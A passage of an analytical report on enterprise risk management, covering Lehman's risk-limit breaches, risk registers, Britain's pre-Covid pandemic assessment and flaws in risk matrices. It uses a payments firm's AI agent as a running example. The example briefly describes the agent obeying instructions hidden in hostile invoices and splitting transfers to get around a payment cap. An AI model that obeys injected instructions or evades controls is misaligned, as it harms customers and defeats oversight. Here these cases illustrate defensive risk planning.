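| 11 September 2007 | $3.5bn, raised four days earlier | $97m over | Usage was within the limit |
| 15 October 2007 | $3.5bn | $769m over, or 22% | Average usage in the previous month was $200m over |
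| January 2008 | $4.0bn, backdated to 3 December | The new limit removed any excess since that date | The new limit, but apparently little about the changed method behind it |

Lehman's chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for a first increase to only $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Managers also changed the formula used to set each year's limit. Valukas's financial advisers calculated that the 2007 assumptions would have given a 2008 limit of about $2.5 billion instead of $4.0 billion. The formula started from forecast revenue, for which Lehman used $21 billion when outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion, so people who wanted to take more risk could justify it by predicting higher revenue.

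The usage figure was also incomplete. In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying a share of Archstone, a large owner of apartment buildings, but left the deal out of the calculation for almost three months while its risk managers tried to work out a stable figure for it. With Archstone included, the bank would have been over its limit for much of that summer.

Before the October board meeting, Christopher O'Meara, the finance chief, had the limit removed from a chart that normally showed it beside usage. He told Valukas that he preferred to explain the excess in person, and that he had told the directors Lehman's capacity was at least $4.0 billion. Usage that day was higher, at $4.269 billion. Several directors later said they would have wanted to discuss the breaches, but none said that knowing more would have changed their views.

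Lehman also exceeded its concentration limits, by 70% in commercial property and 100% in leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have heavy debts. It approved at least 30 leveraged loans that exceeded a separate limit on the size of any one deal. Its regular stress tests, which estimated losses in a crisis, left out commercial property and private equity. In January 2008 a board committee saw an estimated worst-case loss of $3.2 billion. Later that year staff ran experimental tests that included the missing assets, and one showed a loss of $13.4 billion, $10.9 billion of it from those assets. Valukas found that nobody showed those results to senior management.

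Valukas (2010) concluded in his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, that Lehman's models had calculated its risk accurately and that managers had ignored the warnings. He is convincing about the managers but overstates the models' accuracy, since the usage figure omitted Archstone for a whole summer and the stress tests omitted most of the possible loss. Lehman had told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it could not exceed the limit "under any circumstances". When SEC staff learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20% over, they asked only whether the right people inside the bank knew.

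The limit could not restrain Lehman's managers, because they could set it, waive it and decide how to calculate it. Raising a limit is not misconduct in itself. The managers expected the deals to make money, and Valukas found no grounds for a legal claim against them over these decisions, though he noted that the law in Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, sets a high bar for such claims.

### Appetite as a discussion

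Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, argued that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. In his view, ERM treats an organisation like a thermostat, with the board setting a level of risk and controls correcting any departure from it. He denied that an organisation has a single level to set. Eight to Late's summary of the paper, *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), gives the example of a sales department and an audit department, which will want different amounts of risk.

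Power proposed replacing a fixed risk appetite with a process, "risk appetising", in which people with different values and incentives argue about what the organisation should accept. He also thought that compliance paperwork comforts staff because filling in forms is easier than imagining disasters. He suggested business continuity management, which plans how to keep working through a disaster, as a better model because it brings together specialists from different fields. Otherwise, he warned, ERM provides security only in some circumstances, or only the illusion of it.

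COSO has since moved some way towards this view. Martens co-wrote both its 2012 guidance and a 2020 version, which presents appetite as "much more than a metric", according to Journal of Accountancy's *COSO provides new guidance on risk appetite* (2020). He wanted managers and boards to have "deep discussions" about appetite.

Lehman's history supports only part of Power's argument. The bank's real appetite did come from its incentives and ambitions, and its deals were a better guide to that appetite than its official limit. But Lehman's senior managers did discuss how much risk to take. Antoncic stated her figure, others wanted more, and Valukas describes the $3.3 billion as apparently a compromise. She and the head of the credit business also wanted to keep the limit on single deals, but the chief executive and two colleagues overruled them. Discussion gives a cautious minority little protection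 if the majority can outvote it, and a fixed limit is one way to provide that protection. The process Power wanted is most useful before the board sets a limit and when someone asks to change it.

Discussion also helps when a risk has no agreed probability. The payments firm's directors can't agree on the chance that the agent will reveal a customer's address, but they can discuss whether they would be willing to explain the incident to the customer and what they would wish they had done. They might then decide not to give the agent access to addresses.

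### Risks that other people bear

The word "appetite" may discourage criticism. Marshall (2018), in *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite*, warns that a dominant metaphor encourages people to accept its assumptions uncritically. One assumption behind "appetite" is that whoever takes a risk also bears the consequences. This is often untrue when an organisation can harm outsiders.

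Suppose a company has $1 billion of equity and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Limited liability means its shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so the company's expected loss is $10 million a year. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, and people other than the shareholders bear $990 million of it.

Suppose that a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce expected losses by $5 million a year for shareholders and $500 million a year for society. A company that considered only its own expected loss would not buy it. The shareholders would break even only if they had $10 billion at stake.

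This problem remains when nobody knows the probability of disaster. Whether it is 1% or one in a million, shareholders who can lose at most $1 billion bear only a hundredth of the harm from a $100 billion catastrophe. They would lose no more in a $500 billion catastrophe, so a company guided by its own losses has no financial reason to distinguish between the two.

Executives may fear prison or care about the people they could hurt, but guidance on appetite gives them little help with such concerns. "We have no preference for a particular level of appetite," Rittenberg and Martens write. They describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines cost less than compliance. They criticise it for overlooking the risk that the government would shut it down, but do not mention the workers who might be injured.

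Some outsiders can protect themselves by contract. D'Arcy (2009), in *Risk Appetite*, points out that bondholders worry about how much they would lose in a bankruptcy, while other creditors may care only whether the firm will survive long enough to pay them. Bondholders can ask for a higher interest rate and suppliers can ask for payment in advance, but a stranger whom the company might injure cannot negotiate terms with it beforehand.

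One remedy is to give the people at risk a say inside the organisation. In an example by COSO (2018), a fictional university has faculty and students represented on the board that reviews its risk appetite. This is practical when the people at risk are few and easy to identify, but a company that could cause $100 billion of harm may endanger millions of people in several countries. Another option is compulsory insurance. The premium would make the company pay for harm beyond its own equity, if an insurer can price the risk and is large enough to cover it.

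A public body that answers to the people at risk should set the tolerance for harm that a company could not pay for, as happens with airliners and nuclear plants. The company can still set its own appetite for losing its shareholders' money, and it can adopt stricter rules than the public body requires. A public body may know less than the company about the technology, and it may give way under pressure, as the SEC did with Lehman. It may also be too cautious if it hears only from the people who bear the risk and not from those who would benefit, which is one reason ALARP takes costs into account. When it has no defensible probability, it can still impose conditions that the company has no power to waive, like the FAA's ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

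## Risk registers and what they leave out

The payments firm has capped its agent's payments and decided when staff must switch the agent off, and it records these decisions in its risk register. The register is often the only place where a board sees all its organisation's risks together, so a risk that nobody has entered may get no money or attention.

### An entry for the AI agent

| Field | Entry | Does it need a probability? |
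|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent misreads a request or obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice | No |
| Event | It sends money that the customer did not ask it to send | No |
| Consequence | Loss of up to £20,000 a day, refunds, complaints, possible action by the regulator | No, because the cap sets the maximum |
| Inherent score | Unknown; the agent obeyed 12 of 1,000 hostile test invoices | Yes |
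| Controls | Daily cap; second approval for large transfers; daily check of every transfer against the customer's request | Only to show how much they reduce the risk |
| Residual score | Unknown | Yes |
| Owner | Head of payments, who can switch the agent off | No |
| Review date | 1 March, or earlier if the supplier replaces the model | No |
| Trigger for escalation | One unauthorised transfer: switch the agent off and tell the risk committee the same day | No |

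The firm can fill in seven of the nine fields without a probability. The consequence field depends on the controls, though. The loss could reach £60,000 if staff took three days to notice a fault, and much more if the cap failed.

If someone sorts the register by score and the unscored risks fall to the bottom, a board that reads only the top ten won't see the agent. Some scoring grids don't allow blanks at all. *Corporate Risk Register (July 2026)* (2026), from Ireland's Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, places 16 risks on a likelihood scale that runs from "remote" to "already happening", with no category for "unknown". A manager who has no idea how likely a risk is must still choose a category, and the board can't tell that guess from a well-founded estimate. The payments firm would do better to list its unscored risks separately, at the top.

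### How risks reach the register

Organisations often start with a workshop. The payments firm might ask engineers, fraud investigators and customer-service staff to spend an afternoon thinking of ways the agent could lose money. A workshop costs little and brings out unwritten knowledge, but participants can list only the risks they can imagine and are willing to mention in front of their managers.

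A taxonomy, or ready-made list of risk types, can prompt staff to think more widely. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 24 types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 74 earlier frameworks. One type covers problems that arise when AI systems interact, which might lead a firm to ask what happens when its AI agent deals with a supplier's agent. Staff would still have to work out what could go wrong in their own accounts.

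Risks identified from incident reports often enter a register late, because they have already caused harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024. The British government added "digital resilience failure" to its risk register two years later (Defence Online, 2026).

Horizon scanning is meant to shorten that delay. The Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* describes it as systematically monitoring political, economic, social, technological, environmental and security developments to find threats before they disrupt anything. A scanner at the payments firm might read that the agent's supplier plans to let its next model open bank accounts, and add an entry to the register before the model arrives. But many developments come to nothing, and managers will soon ignore a scanner who reports all of them.

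Engineers can also test the agent without a fixed script, trying to make it misbehave. This may reveal a failure that no one had named. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because criminals have more time and different ideas. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. One difficulty is that a frontier model's abilities depend on the instructions and tools users give it, so its developer may not discover what it can do inside a customer's account.

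ISO published separate guidance on emerging risks, ISO/TS 31050, in October 2023. These include risks an organisation has never recognised, familiar risks in an unfamiliar setting and new combinations of risks. ISO accepts that at first an organisation often cannot describe a scenario, estimate its likelihood, foresee the consequences or identify controls, which would leave most of a register entry empty. It advises organisations to keep gathering and recording information, watch for changes in their surroundings and consider similar risks they understand better.

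The payments firm's closest comparison for the agent is a careless clerk. The firm knows how often its clerks pay the wrong account, but a clerk makes one mistake at a time, while the agent could repeat one across thousands of transfers in a day. ISO also suggests recording how fast a risk can develop, which would show this difference. Even so, a bad comparison can be worse than an empty field because it makes a risk look understood, as happened when the British government assessed the risk of infectious disease.

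### Britain's assessment before Covid-19

The British government has produced a classified assessment of national risks since 2005 and a public version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. It still considered pandemic influenza the most serious civil-emergency risk just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, since there had been three in the twentieth century, and that one could kill 750,000 people. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic".

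Officials represented each group of risks by one "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of what might happen. They had two such scenarios for infectious disease.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 101–1,000 deaths; 2,000–10,000 ill |
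| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 ill |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, explains where the smaller figures came from. The health department had based them on a single outbreak, the SARS coronavirus outbreak of 2002 and 2003. Its expert committee had said that another such outbreak was likely but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department put figures in the assessment anyway. Planners who read them had no reason to prepare for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

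The two scenarios also measured different kinds of risk. The influenza figures showed the inherent risk, before any government response, while the 2019 figures for other diseases showed the residual risk, on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Emma Reed, the official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed tracing or quarantine with her. Assessments between 2008 and 2019 also referred repeatedly to a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

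The Inquiry wanted officials to consider several scenarios for each risk and to give less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended in 2021. Considering several scenarios would have helped more, because the 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded only risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. Two dangerous new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared about ten years apart. At that rate, the assessments would exclude a coronavirus pandemic only if fewer than one in 10,000 of these viruses caused a pandemic.

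The outbreak's low estimated death toll did more to hide the danger than its estimated likelihood did. A 3% annual chance of 750,000 influenza deaths gives an expected toll of 22,500 a year. An outbreak that kills 200 people has an expected toll of only 200 a year even if it happens every year, so raising its likelihood could not have brought it near the top of the register.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world had also ranked influenza as the greatest danger. These points are reasonable, but the Inquiry was right to reject the claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". One extra scenario, for a coronavirus that spread like influenza, would have raised the question of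 mass testing.

Vaguer entries would not solve the problem of what risk registers leave out. The Welsh Government's 2019 corporate register used the phrase "disruption event" for every kind of civil emergency. The phrase covered Covid-19 in a sense, but the register contained no specific measures against a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior official, admitted that the general wording probably gave "some inappropriate assurance".

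### Links, slow risks and missing owners

A register normally gives each risk its own line, which can hide the connections between risks. Suppose the payments firm's cap and transfer checks run in its own data centre, while the agent runs on its supplier's computers. An outage there could disable the firm's controls while the agent keeps paying invoices. One line puts the cost of an outage at £2 million and another puts the agent's losses at £20,000 a day at most, but neither covers what the agent could lose if an outage disabled the cap.

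In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, warned Hammond that the national assessment did not capture such links well enough. She agreed to explore the matter, but Covid-19 reached Britain about six months later. Lockdown then contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. The assessments had not fully analysed the harm such measures could do.

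Slow risks are hard to enter in a register because they don't occur on a particular date. Suppose twelve clerks at the payments firm can process payments by hand. Two leave each year, and the firm doesn't replace them because the agent does their work. If the firm needs six to keep operating through an outage, it will have too few after four years. No customer will complain and nobody will file an incident report when that happens, but the next outage will cost more. The firm could still register this risk by entering a staffing level instead of an event, such as "fewer than eight trained clerks".

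Poor public health was one such slow risk in Britain. It made people more likely to die of an infectious disease, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the national assessments had not taken enough account of it. The 2023 register left out climate change, another slow risk, according to Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register*.

Some risks are too broad for any one owner. Britain assigned pandemics to the health department, which could not settle disputes with the Home Office over health checks at the border or with the Treasury over support for people who could not work. The Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead on such emergencies instead. An earlier government review had found that departments were sometimes "reluctant to take responsibility" for new kinds of crisis.

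Other risks embarrass the people who own them. If the payments firm's head of payments earned a bonus for introducing the agent, she has a reason to soften an entry on the risk that it misdirects customers' money, and the engineers who report to her know it. Even a frank entry may achieve little. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018–19 register that poor planning might leave health services unable to respond to an emergency, but the Inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about it.

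### AI in Britain's risk documents

Britain had already added broader pandemic scenarios in 2022, before the Inquiry reported. The government then published its first dedicated assessment of slow risks, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks. UKHSA, the national health security agency, now has its own assessment, which includes a novel coronavirus pandemic. This fills the gap that Covid-19 exposed, but UKHSA still creates only one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Planners could again be unprepared for a disease that differs from its scenario as much as Covid-19 differed from SARS.

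Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science and technology department has a separate AI risk register, which includes scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, appeared in July. It has seven new risks, including cyber attacks on water, data and police systems. Defence Online describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. In these entries, AI is a cause of other risks.

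The "chronic" label suits gradual effects such as job losses, but losing control of an AI system could be a sudden emergency. Planners would then need to know who could shut the system down and how quickly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued after the 2023 edition that officials should assess vulnerability to sudden risks as well as their likelihood. That means examining existing safeguards, response plans and how fast a risk develops. Officials could do much of this for AI without agreeing on a probability.

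Another part of government, the Government Office for Science, has moved away from the single scenario with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which sets out several possible futures to help policymakers plan. There are five, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), ranging from slow progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". *AI Scenarios 2030* is not a statement of policy, so it does not commit any department to preparing for these futures.

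### What large companies disclose about AI

Outsiders can rarely see a company's internal register, so Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, studied public documents instead. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to search for statements that acknowledged any of the repository's 24 AI risks, and people checked the results.

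Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62% (95% interval: 54% to 70%). The largest 100 mentioned discrimination most often (41%), followed by weapons and cyber attacks (35%). None of these 100 companies mentioned the concentration of power or a reckless race between AI developers, though experts in a companion survey rated both among the most severe risks.

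The contrast was sharpest among the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. The payments firm's agent would be misaligned if it learned to split large transfers to get around the cap. The sample omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which are not listed on a stock exchange, so these figures do not describe the leading developers as a whole.

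Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those whose harms fall on other people. This would help explain the attention to discrimination, which can lead to expensive lawsuits. However, a company's public disclosures can differ from its internal register. It may have a detailed entry on misalignment and keep it private, or mention the risk in its annual report and do nothing about it. The researchers emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

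The researchers also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but rarely said which risk it addressed. Saeri and colleagues want companies to disclose the AI risks they face and the measures that address each one. This would let investors and regulators compare companies, but managers might write less candid registers if they expected to publish parts of them.

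## Risk matrices and qualitative scores

The register entry for the payments firm's agent has two blank scores. Many organisations would fill them in with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood and a severity category into one rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices as the tool of choice when there is little or no data.

### Building and reading a matrix

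A team divides likelihood and severity into bands, usually five of each, and numbers the bands in order. It then colours the cells. Green usually means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that someone should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red that the organisation must act. To rate a risk, staff choose a band on each axis and find the cell where the two meet. Many organisations also multiply the two band numbers to get a score. Suppose a company uses this matrix:

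| Chance in a year | 1: under $100,000 | 2: $100,000–$1m | 3: $1m–$10m | 4: $10m–$100m | 5: over $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 60% | 5 yellow | 10 yellow | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4: 30–60% | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3: 10–30% | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 2: 1–10% | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
| 1: under 1% | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 yellow |

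Risk A is an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million, and risk B is a 9% chance of losing $9 million. A scores 3 × 3 = 9 and B scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the company would deal with A first. But A's expected loss is $121,000 a year and B's is $810,000. A scores higher because its probability is just over the 10% line. B's loss is about eight times as large, but both losses fall in the same severity band and so get the same severity score.

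Multiplying a probability by a loss gives an amount of money, but multiplying band numbers doesn't measure anything, because they only show an order. Any other labels in the same order would be equally valid. A risk in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5 scores 5, while one in likelihood band 2 and severity band 3 scores 6. If a company relabelled its bands 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the first risk would score 10,000 and the second 1,000, so their ranking would reverse although neither risk had changed.

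People who use such scores sometimes admit the problem. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in particle radiotherapy, multiplies three ratings to get a score. It concedes that statements such as "twice the risk" are not formally valid for this score, and that averaging several people's ratings is not justified either. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* (2025), a set of governance tools for AI-assisted psychotherapy, multiplies likelihood by impact and acknowledges that this assumes equal steps between ratings, which nobody has demonstrated.

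### Cox's conditions

The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what a matrix would need in order to agree with the underlying quantities. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises his three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every red risk is quantitatively larger than every green one.
- Betweenness: a small change in probability or loss does not move a risk straight from green to red.
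- Consistent colouring: risks of the same size have the same colour, as far as possible.

The third condition has to include "as far as possible" because risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that cuts across the rectangular cells.

The company's matrix fails the first condition. A 0.9% chance of losing $90 million has an expected loss of $810,000, scores 4 and is green. A 61% chance of losing $1.1 million has a smaller expected loss, $671,000, but scores 15 and is red. The company could fix this by colouring the first risk's cell yellow.

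*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* proves that weak consistency also prevents a red cell from sharing an edge with a green one. Risk would increase along the shared edge but be almost equal just either side of it, so a green risk near the high end would be larger than a red risk near the low end.

The lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band can't contain red cells either. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so each of its cells includes risks with almost no expected loss, less than that of some green risks. A matrix that meets Cox's first condition therefore can't rate a catastrophe in that band red, however large the loss would be. In the company's matrix, a 0.9% chance of losing $50 billion is yellow, like risk A, although its expected loss is $450 million a year. The company can divide the lowest likelihood band into smaller ones, but the new lowest band will have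 the same problem.

Cox also found that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more serious events tend to be rarer. He demonstrated this with a matrix that has two bands on each axis. For example, the bands might divide at a 50% chance and a $500,000 loss, with a risk rated medium if it is in the high band on one axis and low if it is in neither. If the chance of each risk is 75% minus ten percentage points for every $100,000 of loss, the medium risks have smaller expected losses than the low ones.

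| Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 15% | $600,000 | Medium | $90,000 |

With these figures, every medium risk has an expected loss below $125,000 and every low risk has an expected loss of at least $125,000. A manager who relied on the ratings would get every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong, while tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

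Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because organisations work hardest to make serious events rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The correlation was −0.81, but every infection that the matrix rated medium still had a larger calculated risk than every one it rated low. The researchers produced a reversal only after adding four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. However, the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk.

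This was a small and favourable test. Only two of the twelve infections were rated medium, and both were so common in donors that they were easy to separate from the rest. The calculated risks also depended on the researchers' own severity values, which ran from 10 for a mild infection to 100,000 for HIV. The outcome Cox described can occur with a negative correlation, but the blood data show that it doesn't always.

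### Matrices in the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 papers by oil and gas engineers that presented matrices as best practice. All 30 treated yellow as "medium risk" and broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of the papers, a rare but very costly event could be rated yellow while events with smaller expected losses were rated red.

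One drilling example had three possible accidents. Its bands were numbered so that 1 was worst, while in most of the other papers the highest number was worst. Thomas and colleagues compared the two numbering methods, using a typical loss for each accident. Multiplying those losses by the accidents' probabilities gives the expected losses below.

| Accident | Chance | Typical loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
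|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

The usual numbering ranks the accidents in reverse order of expected loss. Reversing the numbering moves the blowout from last to first, although every accident stays in the same cell.

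The ranking also changed when the researchers slightly moved the boundaries between likelihood bands. Loss of well control ranked first when the top of each band was 2.15 times its bottom, but loss of drilling fluid ranked first when the multiple was 2.25. A company has no scientific basis for choosing one multiple over the other, and JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the research, notes that many practitioners use the ranges in their company's manual. The top severity band in the drilling example had no upper limit, so a $20 billion disaster would have scored the same as a $50 million one.

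Thomas and colleagues also looked for a tendency to avoid extreme ratings, using six of the papers that gave enough detail. They found 83% of likelihood scores and 52% of severity scores in the middle bands. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because an even spread on a five-band scale would put 60% of scores in the middle three bands. Only the likelihood figure is higher than that, and it could be high because the engineers left out trivial and nearly certain events.

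### What people understand by a rating

Words such as "likely" add another source of error. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist David Budescu and others in which guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Participants still took it to mean probabilities from 43% to 99%. Other research they cite found that people interpret such words differently depending on the context, including how they feel about the outcome. Oil companies also define the words differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

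Numbers on the axes can help, but the usual numbers may mislead. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants compared hypothetical flood risks shown in a matrix or in a short text. In the first experiment, those who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 difficult questions correctly, while those who read the text answered 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

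The second experiment tested different labels for the bands. All participants learned that each band was five times as large as the one before, but some saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Those who saw the larger numbers averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for the others. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the larger numbers directly. Each diagram showed only one or two risks. The participants were members of the public, and professional risk managers might do better, but many people who use matrices at work do so only occasionally. The labels are also easy to change.

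*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to score forecasts made with a risk matrix, using rainfall in Sydney as an example. A forecaster gives a level of certainty for each level of severity. Once the weather is known, a formula adds up points for every severity column except the lowest. A forecasting service could use the scores to see whose warnings were best. The method doesn't work with ratings that multiply certainty by severity. It also needs a regular supply of events, which the fraud team has but the people overseeing the agent do not.

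### What matrices are good for

Thomas and colleagues recommend abandoning matrices for any important decision, but they concede in a footnote that using one may be better than doing nothing, since any method that gets people talking about risks will help. Vatanpour and colleagues give this benefit more weight. They think building a matrix can start a useful conversation about what might go wrong and how well prepared the organisation is, provided that the result informs the decision rather than determining it.

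A matrix can also reveal disagreement. Suppose three managers at the payments firm separately rate the likelihood that the agent will misdirect money, and choose bands 1, 3 and 5. They may discover that one was thinking of any wrong payment, another of a large theft and the third only of hostile invoices. If the chair records the average, 3, the register will show the same rating as if all three had chosen 3. The firm should keep the separate ratings and the reason for each.

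A matrix is more reliable as a coarse screen than its critics imply. If one risk is in a higher band than another for both likelihood and severity, it has the larger expected loss wherever each lies within its bands. The firm can therefore safely put a risk rated 4 on both ahead of one rated 2 on both. It needs better estimates when one risk is more likely and the other more severe, as with a frequent small fraud and a rare catastrophe. A matrix also can't be used to total risks, because no fixed number of low risks equals a medium one, and modeling the firm's combined losses requires amounts that can be added.

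### Bands that each cover a factor of ten

One repair is to make the top of every band ten times its bottom. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues do this in their method for assessing AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method as a ten-level matrix with likelihoods in defined bands of odds and harms from "marginal" to "globally catastrophic". According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which Wisakanto co-wrote, assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm and record their assumptions and uncertainty beside each estimate. The EU's code of practice for AI also allows matrices.

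When each band spans a tenfold range, moving up one band on either axis multiplies the expected loss by about ten, so a team should add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them. Each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss. A risk whose total is at least two higher than another's has the larger expected loss. If the totals differ by one, the risk with the lower total may have the larger expected loss, but by no more than a factor of ten.

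This repair still ranks risks A and B in the wrong order. A's 11% falls in the band from 10% to 100%, B's 9% falls in the band from 1% to 10%, and both losses are between $1 million and $10 million, so A's total is one higher than B's. But a team that knows the rule would treat a difference of one as too close to call and look at the actual figures, a warning it doesn't get from the usual scores of 9 and 6.

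Teams lose this protection if they keep multiplying the band numbers. With tenfold bands, a risk in bands 1 and 5 could have an expected loss a thousand times that of a risk in bands 2 and 3, but it would score 5 and the smaller risk would score 6. The top severity band also needs an upper limit, or a company could again give the same rating to losses of $50 million and $20 billion.

Wide bands are easier to choose than exact probabilities, but errors can build up when a team combines several bands. Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto's method multiplies three probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. If assessors can only narrow each probability to a tenfold range, the result could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. They need to show that whole range in the matrix, because placing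 the risk in a single band would hide most of their uncertainty.

The same applies to the payments firm's agent. The three estimates of its yearly loss from hostile invoices, from £24,000 to £2.4 million, each fall in a different tenfold band. The firm could shade all the cells that fit these figures, but it has no basis for shading any particular cell for failures that nobody has imagined.

### Recording how much is known

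Staff who have to choose one cell for a risk they don't understand are tempted to pick the middle one. A rating of 3 for both likelihood and severity looks moderate and is hard to criticise, but it gives the poorly understood risk the same yellow score of 9 as a risk whose frequency and cost the firm has measured for years.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, proposes a separate rating for the strength of knowledge behind each assessment. In a scheme he developed with Roger Flage, assessors ask whether their assumptions are reasonable, whether they have enough reliable data, whether experts agree, and whether they understand how the event would happen. Knowledge is strong if all the answers are favourable and weak if any is seriously unfavourable. Kutej and Rass similarly treat uncertainty as a qualifier of confidence in an estimate.

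| Risk | Expected loss a year | Strength of knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | £100,000 | Strong | About 400 losses a year |
| Data-centre outage | £400,000 | Medium | Familiar causes, but only two failures in ten years |
| AI agent | £24,000 to £2.4 million from hostile invoices; no figure for other failures | Weak | No incidents, unknown number of attacks, and a model that the supplier may replace |

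The firm could use the third column to require a cap or a stopping rule for every risk with weak knowledge and a severe worst case, whatever its score. It could also forbid managers to accept such a risk solely because the score was low. For fraud, the firm can continue to rely on expected loss.

The ratings are still judgements, and a manager who wants to keep the agent running may rate her knowledge as strong. But the questions behind the ratings are easier to check than a guessed probability. An auditor can ask for the data and find out whether the engineers disagree. The British government's figure of 200 deaths from a new infectious disease would have failed such a check. If officials had printed "weak" beside it, planners would have had a reason to ask what a worse outbreak might look like.

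## Adding risks into one total

A risk matrix can't add risks together, so it can't show the payments firm's board whether the firm would survive a year in which several things went wrong. Many boards want COSO's portfolio view of risk expressed as a single amount of money so they can compare it with the firm's capital and the profit they expect from taking the risks.

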